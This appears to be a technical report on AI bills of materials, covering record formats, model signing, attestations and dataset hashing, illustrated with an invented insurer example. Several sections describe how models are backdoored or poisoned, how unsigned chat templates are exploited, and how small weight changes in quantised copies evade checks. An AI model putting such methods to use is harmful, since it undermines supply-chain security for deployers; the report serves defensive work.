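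The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group aimed more modestly to give companies and public bodies practical guidance on "what is reasonable to expect" in such a record. It left implementation details out of scope and noted that some fields may already be legally required in certain countries. ANSSI, one of the agencies involved, expects the document to change as AI develops.

The objection to a voluntary list seems weaker than it first appears. The general SBOM elements of July 2026 don't create new requirements either, yet CISA calls them the baseline that an SBOM should meet. Friedman and Leiserson say the software list became influential because a wide range of people had agreed on it, and that it then shaped tools, market expectations and regulation. A voluntary AI list could in principle do the same. Their own list is also voluntary, and they call it a starting point and advise legislators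 not to write specific fields into law.

Their point about open-ended fields is harder to answer. The G7 examples of security controls include encryption, physical controls, "administrative measures", the curation of training data, and protection against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read). If one supplier entered "encryption" and another attached forty pages, both would have filled in the field, but no program could usefully compare their entries.

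OpenRegTech's transcription gives each of the 50 fields its own short definition, and some of these already differ from the G7 group's originals. The G7 group defines "dataset dependency relationship" as the software used to create and maintain a dataset, together with any dataset from which it derives. OpenRegTech defines it as a link between a model and the datasets behind it. The G7 group also specifies that the "SBOM author" is the organisation that operates the tool, not the tool itself, whereas OpenRegTech allows the author to be a tool.

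One transcription isn't much evidence, but it only involved restating the list. Suppliers who have to apply the list to their own products will probably diverge more. The change to the dataset field is understandable, because the G7 list has no separate field for which datasets a particular model was trained on. A security team needs that information when somebody discovers that a dataset is poisoned.

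### An invented example

Suppose that an insurer buys a claims assistant, a tool that summarises insurance claims and suggests what to do next. The product, the companies and all the values below are invented. The vendor, Fenwick Software, downloaded base model A from a model hub and fine-tuned it on dataset D, which produced model B. The assistant runs B with the help of software library L. A shortened record in plain labels, which are not those of any official format, might look like this:

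```
RECORD
  Author:          Fenwick Software
  Version:         1.0
  Last updated:    14 September 2026, 09:30 UTC
  Stage:           after build

SYSTEM: Claims Assistant 3.2
  Includes:        model B, library L

MODEL A, version 2.0
  Origin:          Northfield Laboratory
  Supplier:        Northfield's account on a public model hub
  Hash:            SHA-256, 41c9...e07a
  Trained on:      UNKNOWN to the author of this record
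                   (the laboratory does not disclose it)

MODEL B, version 3.2
  Origin:          Fenwick Software
  Derived from:    model A, by fine-tuning
  Trained on:      dataset D
  Hash:            SHA-256, b702...19fd

DATASET D, version of March 2026
  Contents:        past insurance claims, with personal data
  Supplier:        Harrow Claims Services
  Hash:            SHA-256, 9e3d...c486

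LIBRARY L, version 4.1.2
  Identifier:      a Package-URL for this version
  Hash:            SHA-256, 07af...52b1
```

A full record would contain complete hashes and all of L's own dependencies, along with licences and a signature.

If a security company reports malware in version 4.1.2 of library L, the insurer's software can find the match directly. An ordinary SBOM would have been enough to find it.

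If Harrow discovers that an employee tampered with the claims it supplied, the insurer needs the link from D to B. Without that link, the entry for D would show only that the dataset was related to the product. D might have been test data, which would not have affected B's weights.

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in model A. The assistant contains model B, which was fine-tuned from A but has a different name and hash. Without the "Derived from" line, searching for A's name or hash would not lead to B. Under CISA's definition of a dependency, Fenwick could have left A out, because B no longer needs it to run. The line wouldn't show whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning, but the insurer would know that B needs testing.

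The known unknown matters if somebody finds poisoned documents in a public dataset that many laboratories use. The insurer searches its records for that dataset and finds no match. Because A's training data is marked as unknown, the insurer should conclude that it can't tell whether the assistant is affected. If Fenwick had omitted the line, a hurried analyst might have concluded that the assistant was unaffected.

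Fenwick doesn't know what A learned from, so "unknown" is the honest entry, even though the laboratory does know. From the note in brackets, the insurer can see that it should ask Northfield and that it may not get an answer.

### Writing the record in SPDX and CycloneDX

A program can't rely on plain labels like these, because another vendor would choose different ones. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that programs can process and that works with other formats. In practice, this currently means SPDX or CycloneDX.

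The CycloneDX format is still changing. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition of ECMA-424 and defines CycloneDX 1.7, which covers machine-learning models. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, version 2.0 is due in autumn 2026, and the project expects Ecma to approve it in December. The project counts more than 300 tools that use the format, though a tool can process CycloneDX files without using the parts about AI. The project released its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) only in March.

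The SPDX versions are more confusing for a buyer. The Object Management Group, a standards body, published *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX) Version 3.0* (2025), and ISO (2026) is considering version 3.0 as a draft international standard. The ISO standard in force dates from August 2021, three years before SPDX gained its AI fields. A buyer whose contract specifies "SPDX as standardised by ISO" could therefore receive a record in a format without proper fields for a model.

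The SPDX project (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 of its format on 26 January and warned that features might still change or be removed. Its announcements showed no later release by 9 September. Bennet (2026), who co-chairs the project's work on AI and datasets, reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the candidate revises the AI and dataset fields and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

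SPDX 3 groups its fields into profiles by subject. The AI profile covers a model's limitations, training methods and energy consumption, among other things. The dataset profile covers a dataset's type, size, collection method, preparation and availability. A model is an element called an "AIPackage" and a dataset is a "DatasetPackage". The links between them are separate statements, each with a type and a direction. For the claims assistant, one link would record that B is a descendant of A and another that B was "trainedOn" D. Together, the elements and links form a network that a program can follow in either direction.

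CycloneDX is closer to a parts list in which each component has a type. A model has the type "machine-learning-model" and can contain a model card, which in CycloneDX is a structured set of fields for the training parameters, datasets, performance and intended uses. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation of a library that works with the format, reproduces the rule that only models may have a model card. Dataset D can appear inside B's model card or as a component of type "data" that the card refers to.

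CycloneDX records the "derived from" link in the component's pedigree. According to HexDocs' *API reference*, the pedigree is for components that people have modified, redistributed or combined with others. If B is derived from A, B's pedigree would list A among its ancestors.

| Fact | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| B is a model | An "AIPackage" | A component of type "machine-learning-model" |
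| D is a dataset | A "DatasetPackage" | An entry in a model card, or a component of type "data" |
| B learned from D | A "trainedOn" relationship from B to D | D in the dataset list of B's model card |
| B derives from A | A "descendantOf" relationship from B to A | A in the list of ancestors in B's pedigree |
| The assistant needs L | A "dependsOn" relationship | An entry in the list of dependencies |
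| A's training data is unknown | A "no assertion" value where the dataset would be | A statement that the information is incomplete, or a custom property |

### What conversion can lose

An insurer that buys from many vendors will receive records in both formats and may want to convert them into one. Each format has a place for every fact in the example, but the places don't match exactly, so how much information is lost depends on the choices made by whoever writes the conversion program. The losses below follow from the structure of the formats, not from measurements of particular converters.

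SPDX has separate relationships for a model's training data and test data, while a CycloneDX model card puts both in one list. Converting a record from SPDX to CycloneDX can lose the distinction unless the converter preserves it in a description. In the other direction, the converter may have to guess which datasets were used for training and which for testing. A wrong guess could cause a false alarm about poisoned test data or, worse, lead a security team to dismiss poisoned training data as harmless.

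Converting a record from CycloneDX to SPDX can also lose a model's lineage. If model B was built from model A, CycloneDX lists A inside B's entry. A simple converter that reads only the main list of components would miss A and produce a valid SPDX file in which B has no parent. The insurer would receive no error message and would not know that the next warning about A also concerned B.

Some details have a precise field in only one of the two formats. OWASP CycloneDX defines short codes for fine-tuning methods, such as "sft" for training on labelled examples and "lora" for a technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. A converter would probably put these in SPDX 3.0's free-text field about training. SPDX has a field for autonomy, the property the G7 group decided to leave out. CycloneDX allows custom properties for such cases, but another company's software may not recognise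 them.

Outside services pose a similar problem. OWASP CycloneDX has dedicated entries for services that software calls over a network, including their addresses and the direction in which data flows. SPDX adds a profile for services only in the 3.1 candidate, so a converter that writes SPDX 3.0 has to represent these entries some other way. If it drops them, the buyer loses the information the G7 group wanted its data-flow field to provide.

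Neither format has a fully satisfactory way to express a known unknown. People writing SPDX records have traditionally used "no assertion" whether they looked for an answer and failed, never looked, or preferred not to give one. CycloneDX can mark part of an inventory as incomplete or unknown, but has no standard value for "withheld". To follow CISA's practice, Fenwick would have to add a comment, which a converter might drop and another company's program might not be able to interpret.

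Conversion changes the file, so the author's signature on the original record will not verify the converted copy. An insurer that converts its records should keep the originals to check who wrote them and to look up anything lost in conversion.

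## Tying the record to the actual model with hashes, signatures and attestations

Anyone who can edit a record can edit the hashes in it. In the invented record for the insurer's claims assistant, Fenwick Software gives b702...19fd as the hash of model B. An attacker who replaced the model on Fenwick's download server could compute the replacement's hash and paste it into the record. The file would then match the record, and the insurer would load the attacker's model. An unsigned record is therefore an unverified claim, and the insurer can't be sure who made it.

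A signature stops this because nobody can make one without a private key, a secret number that the signer keeps. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the attacker changes even one character of a signed record, the check fails.

Fenwick could sign the record, the model or both. Signing the record protects the hash in it, but this protects the model only for buyers who have the record and check the model against that hash. Signing the model also helps people who download it from a hub and never see a record.

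### Signing a model step by step

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the fragments the model processes) and often a template that arranges the user's text in the form the model expects. If Fenwick signed each file separately, a user would have to collect and check several signatures, and an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all the files with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced this format in June 2025.

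The signing program first computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. An invented manifest for model B might look like this:

```
weights-1.safetensors    SHA-256  5d10...c3e8
weights-2.safetensors    SHA-256  e94b...207a
config.json              SHA-256  18f6...9b4d
tokenizer.json           SHA-256  c05a...71ee
chat-template.txt        SHA-256  7a33...d516
```

The program writes the manifest in a fixed layout, because even an extra space would change its hash. It can also compute a root hash, a single value for the whole collection. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, suggests using the root hash to refer to the model in other documents. Fenwick's record needs a root hash because it gives a single hash for model B, which has five files.

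Next, the program signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file alongside the model. This doesn't change the model files, so the method works for any format.

Fenwick could sign with a key that it keeps for years, but a thief who copied the key could sign models as Fenwick until somebody noticed. The open-source project Sigstore has a method that avoids long-lived keys, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the method for every training pipeline. Fenwick's training program logs in through an identity provider, a service that confirms who controls an account. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a key to that account and lasts only long enough to sign one model.

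The program then publishes the signature and certificate in a transparency log. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes this log as append-only, meaning people can add entries but not alter or remove them. The program also stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model, so the insurer can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

A public log lets Fenwick look for signatures that someone else made in its name. A rogue insider with the right access could still release new models as if the company had signed them, and the company would find out only if it watched the log. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents this therefore seems too strong.

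Finally, the insurer verifies its download with a program that checks the manifest's signature, hashes every file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If any file differs, verification fails. The insurer also has to specify whose signature it expects, since an impostor can validly sign its own model. The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to verify right after downloading and again just before loading the model, in case somebody changed the files in between.

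Verifying a large model every time can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, which has over 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would take more than 40 minutes. A program can save time by hashing several files at once, or several parts of one file. The paper's system does the work on graphics processors, which made verification up to 269 times faster for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. It still depends on the security of the software on both ends and of the service that confirms identities.

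The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates around a model, which developers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent the attack. According to the paper, developers rarely do this on open hubs.

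### Who signs models today

The chip company NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signature themselves with NVIDIA's public certificate. Meta's Llama 3.1 has the badge, but the signature is from NVIDIA, not Meta, and shows that NVIDIA published this copy. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against anything that happened earlier.

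OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF calls this an integration in one place and a prototype in another, so it is unclear how many Kaggle users had it. Automatic signing would probably spread faster than any method that requires effort from model authors. But someone who uploaded a fake from a look-alike account would get a valid signature for that account, and someone who took over an abandoned account name might be able to sign under it.

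IBM signs its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature that may still change in incompatible ways. It tells users to check that the signer is granite.preview@ibm.com. Users need to get the signer's address from a source they trust, because an impostor's page could list the impostor's own address.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists scanners as the main protection on Hugging Face. These look for malware, dangerous pickle files and accidentally uploaded passwords. There seems to be no published count of signed models on the site, so nobody can say with much confidence how common model signing is overall.

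### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who approved the files and that they have not changed since. An insurer that requires a signature from Fenwick's company account will therefore reject a look-alike upload and notice if a hub employee swaps a file.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true only if buyers refuse unsigned models. Otherwise, a dishonest hub could remove the signature, alter the model and offer it unsigned. It could also offer an old version with a genuine signature and a known flaw.

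The signature is still no evidence that the model is safe. If someone at Harrow, which supplied dataset D, had poisoned the data before Fenwick trained model B on it, Fenwick could sign the backdoored model in good faith, and the model would pass all the insurer's checks. LiteLLM's customers were in a similar position in October 2026.

A signature also doesn't make a statement about training data true. If Fenwick signs a statement that it trained B only on D, the signature proves that Fenwick made the statement, but Fenwick could be lying or mistaken. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on accountability here, because a signed lie is tied to its author and buyers can stop trusting that author. This should deter an established company more than an anonymous uploader, who can open another account. It also works only if someone discovers the lie, which is difficult when outsiders can't see the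 data.

A signature doesn't show how the file reached the buyer either. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a package uploaded to two sites has the same Sigstore signature on both. To know which site delivered a file, an insurer needs its own download logs or a separate supplier field in the record.

### Recording how a model was made

An attestation contains a claim about a file as well as the file's hash. *Software attestations*, from the secure software development framework Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), describes attestation as a generalisation of signing in which the signer signs a statement about the file instead of the file itself. The in-toto project maintains the usual format for these statements. Under its *Statement layer specification*, each statement identifies its subject by a hash and puts the claim in a part called the predicate.

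For the training of model B, an attestation might contain the following. The labels are simplified and the values invented.

```
Subject:       model B, root hash b702...19fd
Claim:         how Fenwick trained the model
Inputs:        model A, 41c9...e07a
               dataset D, 9e3d...c486
Process:       fine-tuning program 2.3, three passes over the data
Environment:   container image 60fe...8a12
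Signed by:     Fenwick's training service
```

Matching hashes link each step to the next. If Harrow signed an attestation when it exported dataset D, the hash it recorded for D must match the one listed among Fenwick's inputs. If someone swapped the dataset in transit, the hashes would differ. A program can follow these links from the finished assistant back to Harrow and check a signature at each step. With in-toto, the owner of the process can also specify in advance the required steps and who may sign each one, so a missing step counts as an error.

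According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA build record should contain the identity of the builder, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hashes of everything the build used. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* summarises the 2021 version of SLSA, which had four levels. The lowest required only a basic record, while the highest required that two people review changes and that the build be sealed off from outside influences.

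Such a record can be more useful than a signature alone, because a program can check it against a rule. In the October attack on LiteLLM, a customer's program that accepted only builds from "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the malicious container image, even if no one had noticed the extra hyphen.

Outsiders can check some build records by repeating the build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites rebuild tests in which more than 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system came out bit-for-bit identical. Retraining a model is much less likely to reproduce it exactly, even for someone who can afford to try. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) mentions random choices during training and parallel hardware as reasons two runs can differ. The insurer therefore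 has to trust whoever observed the original run.

### Research systems that observe training

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that acts as the observer. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and some settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and issues a signed in-toto record and a signed AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Developers can't run their own code there because it could falsify the record, which makes the platform less flexible. The prototype handles only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) with one software framework, so Fenwick could not have trained its claims assistant on it.

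Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Vandendriessche and colleagues call this overhead negligible. However, they lengthened the training by making more passes over the data, which doesn't give the platform larger files to hash. The timings therefore don't show how long producing a record would take for a hundred-gigabyte model.

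They also claim in the abstract that their evaluations show reliable detection of unauthorised changes to all files. The security evaluation analyses possible attacks and countermeasures but doesn't report how many attacks were tried and caught. The claim is plausible because a hash comparison should detect a changed file, but it rests on the design rather than a test. They acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will pass, which is the main gap. The platform's defences also depend on outside software. It scans its own containers with Trivy, which criminals compromised in March 2026 as a step towards compromising LiteLLM.

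*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more decentralised approach, in which suppliers sign descriptions of their own datasets, code and weights, along with the links between them. The links record which dataset and training program produced a set of weights, and which weights and other program produced the running product. A security team could follow these links across several companies, for example to find every product whose training code contained a vulnerable library.

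TAIBOM has a software toolkit, but Safronov and colleagues report no experiment and no measurement of overhead. They compare it with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four scenarios and find it better in all of them. They overstate its strengths by including the detection of poisoned data, since hashes reveal only changes made after signing. They also fault SPDX for lacking a way to express a dataset's role, such as training or testing, but SPDX 3 has separate relationships for these.

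TAIBOM acknowledges that "trusted" in its sense doesn't mean secure. If Harrow's dataset turns out to be poisoned, the signatures on it and on everything built from it will still be valid, and somebody will have to withdraw them. TAIBOM has no procedure for withdrawing them yet.

Radanliev and colleagues built their system for trusted research environments, which are locked-down computer systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Small programs run in the same container as the analysis. They log which libraries and models it loads, look up known vulnerabilities, and link the results to a signed record based on CycloneDX.

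The test results are good but limited. Using the records, the researchers rebuilt the software environments at four sites with 98.7% fidelity. The differences came from operating-system libraries that the records did not list. Across 17 workflows, 96.2% of the system's vulnerability matches were correct, and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Checking a record's format took a median of 47 milliseconds, and looking up vulnerabilities took 2.3 seconds per record.

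These were controlled tests with replayed workflows, and Radanliev and colleagues don't report any in which someone tried to tamper with a record. The validation script printed in the paper checks the format of the fields but doesn't require or verify a signature, so a forged record in the correct format would pass.

Other researchers rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed to isolate a program even from the computer's administrator. The hardware can sign a statement of which program ran there and on which inputs. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several such systems. Atlas uses Intel's version, called TDX, and logs the steps of training and use in a ledger that nobody can alter later. Laminator produces signed "property cards" about a model's training, behaviour and statistical properties. AICert ties the training settings and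 dataset hashes to the finished weights using a different component, a security chip that records which software a computer started with.

Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such schemes need special hardware and assume near-perfect isolation, even though Intel's protected environments have leaked information before. They are defending a rival design, AIBoMGen, but want to add this hardware to it later, so they evidently don't consider the objections decisive. Better isolation would not help with poisoned data, because the hardware would correctly attest that the training program had used it.

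| System | Who or what makes the record | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's operator, its containers and the single key that signs everything |
| TAIBOM | Each supplier, for its own components | The suppliers, and the authorities and systems behind their signatures |
| The system of Radanliev and colleagues | Programs in the same container as the analysis | Those programs, the container and the computer it runs on |
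| Atlas and Laminator | Software in a protected area of the processor | The chip maker, the isolation and the software that does the recording |
| AICert | A security chip and a fixed training container | The chip and the software in the container |

### When compression changes the hash

People who run open models on their own computers often load a quantised copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits, instead of the files that the maker signed. A third party has usually made this copy. Its hash differs from the original's, so the maker's signature can't verify it. The third party can sign the copy, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants a new signature after every such change, but a dishonest third party could also sign a sabotaged copy.

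An outsider could test the converter's honesty by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined whether this is possible for GGUF, a common format for quantised models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a usable file. The inputs to the conversion were available for 148 of these. None recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic, and only 19 stated the version of the conversion program. By Liu and Tsai's standard, outsiders could therefore verify none of the 198, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

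The environment matters because the converter calculates scaling factors for small blocks of weights. Different compilers and processors can round the intermediate results differently, which may change a scaling factor and therefore the bytes in the file. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different hashes.

Files may be reproducible despite a score of zero. Liu and Tsai tried with four repositories that disclosed more than most. From the published information alone, they reproduced none of the files in the main 4-bit variant. They then worked out how the compiler had combined arithmetic operations and, for some models, how the converter had compressed each part. With these missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on the x86 processors common in PCs, and five of eight on Arm processors. A file from an older version of the conversion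 program did not match. The trial was small, but it suggests that the main problem is poor record-keeping.

Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested and made the model's perplexity only 0.06% worse. The usual conversion program, llama.cpp, does not use it by default. Some conversions also depend on statistics from running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics, the result did not match, so whoever converts the model has to publish the original statistics and include their hash in a signed manifest. None of the specifications they examined, including CycloneDX, requires this.

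If exact reproduction fails, a verifier might tolerate small differences, but an attacker could hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly spread changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could escape notice, and a more targeted change evaded their statistical check. Even an exact match is little evidence that the original model is safe, because an honest conversion of a model sabotaged by its maker would also match exactly.

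### Hashing large and changing datasets

Datasets cause a different problem, because they can be enormous and people keep correcting and extending them. With an ordinary hash, Harrow would have to process the whole of dataset D again after changing one claim. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose that D consists of four files, one for each month from January to April:

```
                 root
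               /      \
            h12        h34
           /   \      /   \
         h1    h2   h3    h4
         Jan   Feb  Mar   Apr
```

The program hashes each file to get h1 to h4. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34. Then it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, which is the only value Fenwick's record needs.

If Harrow corrects the March file, it recomputes h3, h34 and the root, and reuses everything else. This saves little work with four files. With about a million, the tree has 20 levels above the file hashes, so a change to one file requires 21 new hashes instead of a million. The tree also lets someone check one part without seeing the rest. To confirm that the March file belongs to D, the insurer needs only that file, h4, h12 and the signed root, not the personal data in the other months.

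Every correction to the dataset still produces a new root, as it should, because model B was trained on the old version. Fenwick should keep the root from the day of training in its record of B, even after Harrow publishes a better version.

For data that changes constantly, Gan and Ghodsi also use lattice hashing, in which the program hashes each item separately and adds up the results. For two sets of items S and T with nothing in common,

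hash(S and T together) = hash(S) + hash(T).

If Harrow has to delete one customer's claims, it can subtract their hashes from the total without touching the other claims.

With these methods, updates take little computation, but somebody still has to hash all the data at least once. For datasets of petabytes (millions of gigabytes), Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample. If the sample is fixed at signing, an attacker can alter everything outside it without being detected. It would be safer to hash everything once in a tree and let each verifier pick its own random sample to check against the signed root.

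A rough calculation can help set the size of that sample. Souly and colleagues planted working backdoors with 250 documents, and a training set of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 million documents of the length they used. If an attacker replaced 250 of these after signing, a random check of 0.1% of the documents would have about a 22% chance of including at least one replacement. Checking 1% would raise the chance to about 92% but would require reading 1.55 million documents.

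Some large datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents the user downloads. A hash of the list doesn't detect changes to the pages themselves. Gan and Ghodsi cite research by Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could obtain an expired domain name from such a list and replace the content there. To guard against this, the publisher has to hash the contents when collecting them. Users can then discard any content that no longer matches, but they will also lose every page with a harmless change, such as a corrected typo.

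## How records are produced and how complete they are

Hashes and signatures protect a record from changes only after it has been written. A developer can record the facts while a model trains, or anyone can reconstruct them later from the model's public page. The developer has access to everything that goes into the model, but a reconstructed record can draw only on what the publisher chose to put on the page. The large measurements all cover reconstructed records, because researchers can make those without anyone's permission.

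### Recording facts while a model trains

Many developers already log their training runs so they can compare them. MLflow, a program for this purpose, stores each run's settings and test scores. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies these entries into an SPDX 3.0 record. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, a language model reads the training code and documentation and writes a summary.

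Pepe and colleagues tried the tool on eight open-source projects, after adding MLflow to the training scripts. It produced 124 fields, of which they rated 59% error-free and 32% good with minor omissions. The other 9% or so had substantial gaps or factual errors. Settings and scores copied directly from MLflow were consistently correct. The language model did well when the facts were explicit, but it sometimes invented details or lost track of the content of long files, which the tool gives it in overlapping pieces. The sample was small, and the researchers were rating their own tool.

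An invented sentence is arguably worse than a blank, because it looks like any other completed field. Someone would have to check the generated text against the project, which would use up some of the time the tool saves.

The completeness of a record made during training also depends on who controls the training. AIGen records what the developer's own script logs to MLflow. If Fenwick Software, the invented vendor of the claims assistant, trained model B on an extra dataset without logging it, the record would omit that dataset. The platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built avoids this by running the training itself and signing the result, but it covers only the training step, not earlier steps such as data cleaning. Neither tool can go back and record how a model that is already public was trained.

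### Reconstructing a record from a model's page

The best-known option for those models is probably the OWASP AIBOM Generator. The user enters the name of a Hugging Face model, and the tool reads the model card, licence, configuration files and metadata (a block of labelled entries at the top of the card). It writes what it finds into a CycloneDX file and, according to OWASP, adds a checklist of fields and a completeness score. OWASP warns that metadata quality varies and that much of the information is unstructured. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks, scoring and extraction among the project's aims, so results from the current version may not hold for later ones.

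Such a tool has to assume that the files on the page came from the training the page describes. Vandendriessche and colleagues criticize ALOHA, a similar generator, for this assumption. If someone replaced the weights but left the model card unchanged, the tool would produce a record of the original model.

### Scores for 97,940 models

In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues at the University of Alabama published the largest test of the OWASP tool. They started from a snapshot of 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face. Generating a record for each would have taken too long, and Hugging Face limits how many requests a program can make, so they kept only the models with more than 100 downloads. This left 97,940 models, about one in 30, of which 84% are text generators.

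The records scored 54.31 out of 100 on average, and all the scores fell between 46.6 and 68.7. The tool calculates a score for each of five categories of fields, adds them up and applies a penalty:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

final score = (sum of the category scores) × penalty factor

The averages from the study give the following points.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Points |
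|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 |

A record loses 10% of its score if it lacks two or three fields that the tool treats as critical, and 20% if it lacks four or more. It loses another 5% if it lacks at least five "important" fields. A 5% penalty on 57.0 gives 54.2, very close to the reported average. The small difference probably means that the penalty did not apply to a few models.

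Much of the score does not depend on how well the publisher documented the model. The tool itself fills in some required fields, such as the name of the data format and a serial number. Two of the four links lead back to the model's page and its download location. Putting the lowest observed share for each category into the formula gives 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty, which is the lowest score in the study. A model therefore seems to get about 46.6 points just for being on the hub, and the average model scored less than eight points more.

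The counts for individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 (73.14%) |
| Link to source code | 57,496 (58.70%) |
| Datasets | 38,542 (39.35%) |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 (13.50%) |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 19 (0.02%) |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | None |

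Erfan and colleagues give no figures for hashes or parent models, so a security team can't tell from this study how often a generated record would contain either.

Models with a research paper tend to have more complete records. About 65% of their records list a dataset, compared with 35% for other models. A declared licence is a less reliable sign of a complete record. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 84% of the records without a licence include technical limitations, compared with 37% of those with one.

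Many of the 269 models that reached the top score of 68.7 are compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, often in the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai found gaps in GGUF repositories, so a copy can get the top score in the OWASP ranking even if a buyer cannot check that its weights came from the original.

### Why a filled field may be false

Counting filled fields can make records look more complete than they are. Of the 97,940 records, 99.99% contain a description, but only 211 of those descriptions are meaningful. The rest are placeholder text.

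That kind of emptiness is easy to detect. The formula can't detect a specific, plausible entry that is wrong, because it only counts whether a field is present. If Fenwick listed the wrong dataset for model B, the record would get the same points as an accurate one. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 records by hand to check that their software had copied the scores correctly. They did not compare the entries with the facts about the models, and they say the results measure documentation, not a model's quality or safety.

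The formula also treats each field as either present or absent, so it handles known unknowns badly. Suppose Fenwick honestly enters "not disclosed" for the training data of model A. If the tool counts the field as filled, Fenwick gets full credit for providing no data. If the tool counts it as empty, Fenwick would score higher by guessing. A buyer who requires a minimum score from suppliers could then reward the guess.

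### Information that the tools miss

An empty field also doesn't necessarily mean the publisher omitted the information, because the tool may have missed it. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, examined why fields end up empty. Their tool, like OWASP's, turns Hugging Face pages into CycloneDX records. In February 2025, they tested it on 312 models chosen at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes.

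ALOHA filled 60.74% of the fields that D'Avino and colleagues examined and left 1,470 empty. The researchers then read the model cards to find out why. For 77.62% of the empty fields, the information wasn't on the card. For 21.56%, it was under a heading that ALOHA didn't search, and for the remaining 0.82%, it was on a card that readers could open only after accepting conditions.

Inconsistent headings in model cards are an obstacle. Hugging Face provides a template, but many publishers ignore it. Among the 10,000 most-downloaded models, only 699 cards have the template's "Uses" heading, while 1,189 have "Usage". ALOHA helps by treating common variants as equivalent, but a section headed "Usage" may explain how to run a model rather than what it is for.

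Nobody seems to have published a comparison of several generators on the same set of models. The results for ALOHA and the OWASP tool come from different samples, more than a year apart, but some of the gaps between the results are too large for the differences in sample and date to explain.

| Field | ALOHA, 312 models | OWASP tool, 97,940 models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 91.03% | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 28.21% | 39.35% |
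| Description | 42.95% | 99.99%, but meaningful in only 0.22% |
| Performance metrics | 13.14% | 0% |
| Intended use | 24.68% | 0% |

ALOHA found intended uses for about a quarter of its sample, which suggests that about 400 of the 1,643 models it sampled from had them. Most of those models were also popular enough to appear in the Alabama study, yet the OWASP tool recorded no intended use for any of that study's 97,940 models. Most likely, this version of the tool doesn't extract that field or puts the text somewhere else. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so their zeros don't prove that publishers wrote nothing.

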